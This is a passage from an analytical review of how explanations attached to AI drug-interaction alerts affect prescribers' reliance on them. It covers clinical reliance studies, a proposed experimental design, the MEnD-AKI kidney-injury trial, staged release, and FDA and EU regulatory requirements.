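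| Output | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the brief answer. They did better with step-by-step reasoning mainly because they followed correct diagnoses more often. The model was also right about 16 of the 20 patients when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 when it gave a brief answer. The benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. It was not significant when they included only the patients for whom all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, but this restriction removed cases in which the form of the output could have mattered most.

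The radiologists accepted more correct advice without clearly accepting more wrong advice, which is still a better result than simple persuasion would produce. But they don't seem to have done this by finding flaws in the reasoning. When the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step explanation contained an error, they followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, slightly more than when the explanation was correct.

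The list of five diagnoses did worst when the model was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete and discourage people from thinking of anything else. An interaction alert that listed several possible mechanisms might have the same effect, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Accuracy and confidence

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that physicians who saw an AI's prediction with a written explanation were not significantly more accurate than those who saw the prediction alone. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Each physician saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with a heat map, similar photographs or an explanation written by a language model. On average, the AI was right in about 9.5 of the 12 cases.

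Wrong predictions barely reduced the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of output they saw, but the task was so hard that wrong advice could do little damage. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If that rate also applied to the cases that the AI got wrong, accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 percentage points, even if every physician followed every wrong prediction. Xu and colleagues interpret the small drop as resilience, but better evidence of resilience comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. The students were more likely than the physicians to be right when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong.

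A second experiment, with 623 members of the public, left much more room for the AI output to reduce accuracy. Participants had to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole, and they were right 69.7% of the time without AI. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI output.

| Output | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
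| Prediction with written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so it helps overall only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Each participant saw ten correct predictions and two wrong ones, so the explanations had a net benefit in this study. If prescribers reacted to unfamiliar pharmacology as these participants did to unfamiliar skin conditions, explanations from an interaction model that is usually wrong about new drugs would do more harm than good for those drugs.

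The misleading explanations tended to exaggerate ambiguous features and seldom contained invented signs. For one harmless mole that the AI had labelled melanoma, the explanation stated that the two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, so the text gave a plausible medical reason for the wrong answer.

The written explanations benefited physicians by making their confidence match their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.494 with the explanations and 0.084 without AI, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the AI was wrong, confidence also matched accuracy better with written explanations than with other kinds of explanation. However, only about a quarter of the 153 physicians saw written explanations, and the main comparison was with no AI rather than with an AI prediction alone.

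Confidence that better matches accuracy could matter in prescribing, because a doctor who is rightly unsure about an alert can call a pharmacist before changing the order. The physicians couldn't ask anyone in this experiment, so the experiment doesn't show whether their doubts would have led to better decisions.

The order of events also mattered. Among physicians who saw the AI output before making their own diagnosis and were also given written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher than among those who diagnosed first. Doctors usually see an interaction alert after they have chosen a drug, which may give them some protection. They would lose that protection if the software recommended a drug before they chose one.

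### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

A wrong explanation may be harder to reject if it comes with a real source. In the preprint *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and uses a language model to answer from them. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

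CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows what happened when only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

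Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources. Among questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting source and 65.8% of the time when most did not. In the cases where a source seemed to support CORA, physicians changed 93 wrong answers to right ones and 15 right answers to wrong ones. But the physician had started out right and CORA was wrong in only 23 of these cases, so physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of 23.

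These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomise which answers had convincing sources. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have judged CORA's sources more generously, in which case the doubt would explain both the rating and the switch. To isolate the effect of the sources, researchers could show everyone the same wrong answer, giving half a source that seems to support it and the rest an irrelevant one.

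The problem could easily arise with drug interactions. An alert could cite the itraconazole label to support the false claim that itraconazole raises pravastatin levels by inhibiting CYP3A4. The label does describe the inhibition, but it is not evidence that CYP3A4 clears pravastatin.

### Should AI advice have to come with an explanation?

People disagree about whether medical AI should have to provide explanations. Opponents of such a requirement argue that proven performance is enough, since doctors already use treatments that experience shows are effective, without always knowing how they work.

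Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) reject this argument in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. They accept that doctors can't explain an individual laboratory result either, but point out that doctors do know how the test works in general. They also note that even a well-tested system will make mistakes. When a doctor disagrees with a system that gives no explanation, the doctor has little basis for deciding which is wrong. Some doctors may follow the system just to avoid blame. Doctors who can see what influenced the recommendation can check whether it makes clinical sense.

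Amann and colleagues acknowledge that explanations help mostly with systematic errors, such as those caused by training a system on the wrong mix of patients, and much less with random ones. They also acknowledge that doctors rarely have time to investigate why they disagree with a system.

Their paper is a conceptual argument, and the experiments above give only weak support to the idea that explanations help busy clinicians catch errors. But explanations can also help developers see what a model relies on and find faults before any doctor uses it. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital that seemed to identify high-risk patients from X-rays. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used for those patients, and it did much worse elsewhere.

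A pharmacist who reviews interaction statements before release also has more time than a doctor placing an order. The case for requiring developers to give reviewers the reasons and evidence behind an alert is therefore stronger than for requiring alerts to show every prescriber a mechanism.

### A false but familiar enzyme explanation

None of these studies tested an interaction alert with a false mechanism, so we can only infer how their results apply to one. The false claim about pravastatin shows how an explanation could either expose the error or make it more convincing. A doctor who knows that pravastatin hardly depends on CYP3A4 can reject the explained alert at once, whereas a bare warning would give that doctor nothing specific to check. But a doctor who remembers only that itraconazole interacts with statins through CYP3A4 will find the explanation familiar, and might then avoid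 pravastatin, the statin that would have solved the problem.

Whether the explanation helps overall depends on how many doctors know the fact about pravastatin that shows it is wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of doctors would reject the false alert if it gave no reason. With the explanation, 95% of those who know the fact reject the alert, but only 20% of the others do. If half of all doctors know the fact, 57.5% reject the alert, which is better than with no explanation. If only 10% know it, 27.5% reject the alert, which is worse. The explanation helps overall if more than about 27% of doctors know the fact.

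Few prescribers will know which enzymes clear a newly approved drug, and interaction models make most of their mistakes on new drugs. Prescribers would therefore find a false mechanism hardest to spot when the drug is new, which is also when the model is most likely to give one. The risk would be smaller on a ward where doctors dismiss most alerts unread, but only because they would miss most explanations, including the correct ones.

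False reassurance may be a bigger danger than a false warning. ExDDI can generate a statement that two drugs have no known interaction only because the databases lack an entry for the pair. Students in Lyell's study missed 77.8% of the unsafe drugs when the software wrongly gave no warning. A statement like ExDDI's might make prescribers even less likely to check than the absence of a warning does.

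Checking each step of a mechanism against the source for that step would expose the false claim about pravastatin. A pharmacist should do this before prescribers see the alert. Leaving it to prescribers would be risky, since most of the students in Lyell's study followed false alerts even though they could open a drug reference with one click.

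## Testing an explained alert before and after release

A pharmacist's review can keep false statements about an interaction's mechanism out of an alert, but it can't show that the true ones improve prescribing. To test that, researchers would have to show prescribers the same patient cases with different versions of the alert, and make some of the alerts wrong.

### Five versions of one alert

Suppose a patient who takes a statin needs itraconazole. A flag is correct if the statin is simvastatin and wrong if it is pravastatin. The table shows what prescribers would see in each version.

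| Version | Simvastatin (correct flag) | Pravastatin (wrong flag) |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bare flag | The two drugs and a warning of muscle damage | The same warning |
| Flag and action | Adds "Pause the statin or choose another" | Adds the same advice |
| Flag, action and true mechanism | Also adds "Itraconazole inhibits CYP3A4, which clears most simvastatin" | Also adds "Itraconazole inhibits CYP3A4, which clears very little pravastatin" |
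| Flag, action and false mechanism | Also adds "Itraconazole inhibits CYP2C9, which clears most simvastatin" | Also adds "Itraconazole inhibits CYP3A4, which clears most pravastatin" |

The flagged interaction with pravastatin doesn't happen, so it has no mechanism to explain. The true statement about pravastatin therefore gives the real enzyme facts, which contradict the flag. The false statement about simvastatin accompanies a correct warning but names the wrong enzyme. A doctor who believed it might switch the patient to atorvastatin, which, like simvastatin, depends on CYP3A4.

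Each step down the table changes one thing. Comparing no alert with the bare flag measures the effect of being warned, and adding the action measures the effect of advice. Comparing the third and fourth versions measures the effect of a true mechanism. The last two versions differ by only a word or two, so if prescribers respond to both in the same way, they are reacting to the presence of an explanation and not to its content.

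A hospital that compares only its old bare flag with a complete redesign can't tell which parts of the redesign helped. Suppose the redesign adds a recommended action, which prevents ten errors per 100 alerts, and an explanation of the mechanism, which causes three. The redesign would prevent seven errors per 100 alerts overall, and the hospital would credit the explanation with part of that improvement even though the explanation had reduced it.

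The advice in the example deliberately leaves the choice of statin open, so that prescribers have a use for the mechanism.

The test should use several pairs of drugs, because participants may already know about any one interaction. A set of 20 patients could cover interactions that involve enzyme inhibition, enzyme induction, QT prolongation and poor absorption, with correct flags for half the patients and wrong flags for the rest. Some of the drugs should be unfamiliar. Researchers can imitate a newly approved drug by inventing one and writing a mock label that participants can open. They should also add a few patients with a real interaction that the software doesn't flag, to see whether prescribers who get used to explained alerts stop looking for problems themselves.

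### Deciding what counts as a correct decision

A doctor who stops simvastatin and starts atorvastatin has accepted the alert but made a poor choice. The researchers should therefore judge the final prescription and the plan, and record:

- **Correct decisions:** the order and plan match an answer that experts accepted in advance.
- **Harmful acceptances:** the prescriber follows a wrong alert and leaves the patient worse off, for example by stopping a drug the patient needs.
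- **Harmful overrides:** the prescriber continues a dangerous order without adequate precautions.
- **Time:** how long the prescriber takes from the appearance of the alert to the final order.
- **Reference checking:** whether the prescriber opens a drug label or asks to speak to a pharmacist.

Trust and usefulness ratings can go in a questionnaire at the end. They may explain why prescribers dislike an alert, but they can't replace a record of what prescribers decide.

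At least two pharmacists and a physician should independently write the reference answers from drug labels and clinical trials, without seeing the alerts. Many patients will have several acceptable answers, such as pausing simvastatin or switching to pravastatin. If the experts still disagree after discussing a patient, the researchers should leave that patient out of the main analysis, since any score would depend on which expert they believed.

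### When acceptance and correctness move apart

Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of correct alerts from 50% to 65% and acceptance of wrong alerts from 30% to 60%. This could happen if the system looked for a mechanism to support every alert and found true ones for correct alerts but false ones for wrong alerts. For simplicity, the table treats a decision as correct only if the prescriber accepts a correct alert or rejects a wrong one. All figures are per 100 alerts.

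| Outcome | 80 alerts correct, no explanation | 80 alerts correct, explanation | 30 alerts correct, no explanation | 30 alerts correct, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts accepted | 40 | 52 | 15 | 19.5 |
| Wrong alerts rejected | 14 | 8 | 49 | 28 |
| Correct decisions | 54 | 60 | 64 | 47.5 |
| All alerts accepted | 46 | 64 | 36 | 61.5 |

Prescribers accept more alerts in both hospitals, but the number of correct decisions rises by 6 where 80 alerts are correct and falls by 16.5 where only 30 are. A vendor that reported only acceptance could call the explanation a success in either hospital.

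The explanation adds 15 correct decisions for every 100 correct alerts and removes 30 for every 100 wrong ones, so it helps only if more than two-thirds of the alerts are correct. The experiment must therefore report acceptance separately for correct and wrong alerts. Researchers may show equal numbers of each to get reliable estimates, and a hospital can then use the separate rates to recalculate the result for its own mix. The recalculation is approximate because prescribers who see many wrong alerts may become more sceptical of all alerts.

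Counting decisions also treats every error as equally bad. With 30 correct alerts, the explanation prevents 4.5 overrides of them and causes 21 acceptances of wrong alerts. It would still reduce total harm if a missed interaction were, on average, more than about 4.7 times as harmful as an unnecessary change. That might be true for a drug pair that can stop the heart, but is less likely for one that slightly raises a drug level. The researchers should publish both error counts so that readers can apply their own weights.

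### Who sees which version

Doctors range from overriding nearly every alert to accepting nearly every one. If each doctor treats patients with all five versions of the alert, researchers can compare the versions within the same doctor, which removes much of this variation. They would rotate the versions so that no patient always appeared with the same one.

If each prescriber sees more than one version of an alert, one version can affect how they respond to the next. For example, a prescriber who learns from one alert that CYP3A4 clears simvastatin can use that knowledge in a later case where the alert has no explanation. Prescribers who notice that an alert gives a false mechanism may also distrust the true ones in later alerts. Giving each prescriber only one version avoids both problems but requires more participants.

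The number depends on how alike one person's answers are:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

- **Design effect** is the factor by which the researchers must increase the number of decisions.
- **m** is the number of decisions per prescriber.
- **ICC**, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between prescribers.

A study needs about 167 independent decisions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level. If each prescriber judges ten correct alerts and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.1 (an invented value), the design effect is 1.9. The study then needs about 317 decisions, or 32 prescribers, per version. Five versions would need 160 prescribers. Showing that the explanation affects correct and wrong alerts differently would need more still, because that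 comparison combines the random errors of two estimates.

Researchers can't ethically attach false mechanisms to real patients' prescriptions, so they have to run that part of the test in simulation, as *How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?* did with unsafe advice.

A live trial could compare alerts that show only the action with alerts that also show a checked mechanism. Randomising individual clinicians works if each one writes and follows up their own orders. On a ward where several doctors share patients and a pharmacist, people will see or hear about each other's alerts, so it is better to randomise whole wards or hospitals. Because results can vary a great deal between sites, researchers should include several sites of each kind and account for site in the analysis. Veeva's *Drug Targeted Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury*, a trial registration, describes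 an earlier alert trial with substantial differences between sites.

### MEnD-AKI: a good model and a poor alert

MEnD-AKI, a large trial reported in October 2026, shows that a hospital can have an accurate model and still gain nothing from it. The trial tested alerts about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that some drugs can cause or worsen. It followed an AI model's predictions to a pharmacist and then to a doctor, but did not test interaction alerts or compare explanations.

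*What MEnD-AKI Revealed About AI Alerts, With Sandra Kane-Gill, PharmD, MS* (Kane-Gill, 2026) describes the results of using a deep-learning model to predict which hospital patients would develop at least moderately severe kidney injury (stage 2 of 3) within 48 hours. The model's alerts went to pharmacists, who sent doctors recommendations about the patients' medicines. According to BiotechHunter's *Multi-hospital Electronic Decision Support for Drug-associated Acute Kidney Injury*, lower-priority recommendations (Level A) gave general advice from guidelines, while high-priority ones (Level B) were about specific drugs and could include stopping a drug, changing its dose or ordering tests.

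The investigators randomised 38 groups of hospital services in eight hospitals to this system or to usual care with a passive alert in the medical record. Among 5,939 patients, 50.8% in the pharmacist group and 42.9% in usual care had major kidney complications within 30 days. However, patients in the two groups differed in their other illnesses from the start. The raw percentages imply that the odds of a complication were about 1.37 times as high with the pharmacist system, but after adjustment the ratio was 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.35. The trial therefore found no clear benefit or harm. The imbalance also shows a risk of randomising services instead of patients, because differences between groups are less likely to even out when there are fewer units to randomise.

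The model had performed well in earlier validation, with an AUROC of 0.82. This means that in 82% of pairs made up of one patient who later develops the injury and one who doesn't, the model gives the first a higher score. AUROC doesn't measure what share of alerts will be correct, which also depends on how common the injury is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will develop it, and the hospital sets the alert to catch two-thirds of them while wrongly flagging a fifth of the others, which is about what an AUROC of 0.82 allows. The hospital would get 33 correct alerts and 190 false ones, so only about 15% would be correct. The same problem arises with interaction models when most of the pairs they screen are harmless.

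In the trial, 52.3% of the alerts were not actionable. Kane-Gill attributes some of this to missing data. Doctors had often recorded chronic kidney disease in their written notes but not in the coded medical history, so the model could classify a long-standing problem as a sudden one. An out-of-date medication list can cause similar errors in interaction alerts.

Delivery was another weakness. The investigators intended pharmacists to phone doctors with the Level B recommendations, but only 12% went by phone and the rest by email. The prediction covers 48 hours, so an email left unread overnight uses up much of the time available. A better explanation would not have helped a doctor who hadn't opened the email. Sending an uncertain interaction alert to a pharmacist for review could cause a similar delay, and the patient may take both drugs before the answer reaches the prescriber.

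These weaknesses plausibly contributed to the result, but the trial can't show that fixing them would protect patients. The advice itself may have been too weak to change the outcome. In ESTOP-AKI, another randomised trial, an intervention triggered by AI also failed to prevent kidney injury, and Koyner called for research into which drug changes help (Pharmacy Times, 2026). Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reports more encouraging results from a trial of simpler alerts with more than 5,000 patients. Doctors stopped significantly more of the potentially harmful drugs, and one subgroup of patients had better outcomes.

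### Silent running and staged release

Before releasing a new interaction alert, a hospital can run it silently. The software checks live orders and records what it would have displayed, but shows nothing to prescribers. Pharmacists then review a sample of these alerts and note whether each one was correct and whether the prescriber could have acted on it. They should also review some orders that triggered no alert, to look for missed interactions. If a reviewer finds a patient in immediate danger, the hospital must tell the prescriber.

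Silent running lets the hospital estimate its own share of correct alerts. If pharmacists review 200 alerts and find 160 correct, the true share is probably between about 74% and 85%, which is above the two-thirds needed in the worked example. But suppose only 12 of those alerts involved newly approved drugs, and five of the 12 were correct. The true share for new drugs could be from about 19% to 68%. The hospital should review extra alerts for new drugs before it shows prescribers explained alerts for those drugs.

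The hospital can then release the alert to a few wards and add others in random order, as the nine Dutch intensive care units did. Staggering the release lets the hospital compare wards with and without the alert during the same months. Staff should agree beforehand on what would stop the release, such as serious harm from accepting an alert or an alert rate far above the one measured when the alert ran silently. They should also record when each alert reached a person and when that person opened it, since MEnD-AKI shows how far the actual route can differ from the planned one.

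After release, pharmacists should review a sample of overrides and judge whether each was appropriate, if possible without knowing whether the alert included a mechanism. They also need to review accepted alerts, because a review limited to overrides would miss errors such as a doctor needlessly stopping pravastatin because of a false alert.

### Checking again after an update

An alert can change after a hospital has tested it. The developer may retrain the interaction model, a record in the drug database may change, or a supplier may replace the language model that words the explanation. Even a change in the medicines a hospital stocks can alter the mix of alerts.

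The hospital or developer should keep a fixed set of drug pairs with known answers and rerun it after every update. The set should include pairs that interact, pairs that don't, and close comparisons such as simvastatin and pravastatin. Software can list every changed flag, enzyme or direction for a pharmacist to review. Any new mechanism statement goes through the same source check as the originals.

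Overall accuracy isn't enough to judge an update, because it would improve even if the update corrected 50 minor alerts but introduced one false statement about a widely used drug.

A large update may also justify another period of silent running or another small experiment. If a new language model's explanations are more persuasive but no more accurate, the earlier results on how prescribers respond to wrong alerts may no longer apply.

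### What the FDA asks for

US law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from device regulation, if it meets four criteria. The fourth requires that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA first issued final guidance on the criteria in 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that this guidance drew criticism. The agency revised it on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. FDA staff explained in a presentation on the update that the four criteria in the law had not changed.

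The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that the software or its labelling give:

- its purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the medical information it uses as input
- a plain-language account of how developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data and study results
- relevant facts about the patient, including what is missing or unknown

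The guidance also recommends putting the most useful information first and making further detail available, to avoid overloading the user. Developers may need usability tests to show that professionals can review the basis. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways.

None of this specifically requires a biological mechanism or a SHAP chart, but an alert with no explanation would probably not be enough. One of the guidance's examples fails the fourth criterion partly because users can't see which variables most influenced its recommendations.

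Drug-interaction notifications are among the examples of software that is not a device, provided they also meet the fourth criterion. These examples rely on current FDA-approved labelling, other up-to-date and peer-reviewed sources, or known interactions. They don't clearly cover an interaction that a model has predicted but nobody has documented, so a developer shouldn't assume that such an alert is exempt. According to a footnote, interaction alerts should link directly to a trusted, current source, such as the DailyMed collection of drug labels.

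Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because professionals are unlikely to have time to review its basis. National Law Review warns that "time-critical" could cover many health care settings. Some prescribing decisions are urgent, such as how to treat a failing heart rhythm, though the choice of a statin rarely is. The guidance also discusses automation bias, but a doctor can have access to the basis of an alert without reviewing it, for example by dismissing the alert in three seconds.

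### What the EU asks for

EU law is more likely to treat an interaction alert as a medical device. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* concerned French prescribing software. As Garnier explains, the court held that a function is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, even though the rest of the program may not be. The court was applying a directive that the EU has since replaced.

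Under the EU AI Act, an AI medical device counts as high-risk if EU medical device rules require an outside body to assess it. Those rules generally require this for software that informs treatment decisions, so many AI interaction alerts will probably be high-risk.

Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, with instructions that describe its capabilities and limits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly and override it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that human oversight is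 meant particularly for risks that remain after a system has met the other requirements, including transparency and accuracy.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other safety laws. The law firm CMS includes medical devices in the later group. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* noted that machinery was exempted from the Act's direct requirements but medical devices were not, so makers of AI medical devices will probably have to follow both the Act and medical device law.

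These duties apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A major redesign of an interaction alert's model could therefore end its exemption. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

### What compliance leaves untested

Neither the FDA guidance nor these EU duties require a developer to show that prescribers decide better with an explanation than without one. Software that meets the FDA's four criteria isn't a device, so the agency doesn't assess its safety and effectiveness before sale. The EU requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but a model's accuracy doesn't measure how prescribers use its output. Awareness of automation bias isn't enough to prevent it, since most of Lyell's students followed false alerts despite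 a warning.

An alert could satisfy the rules on information and oversight and still lead doctors to stop a suitable statin. A hospital that buys an explained alert should therefore ask the vendor for the regulatory documents and for data on how often prescribers accepted correct alerts and how often they accepted wrong ones, with and without the explanation.
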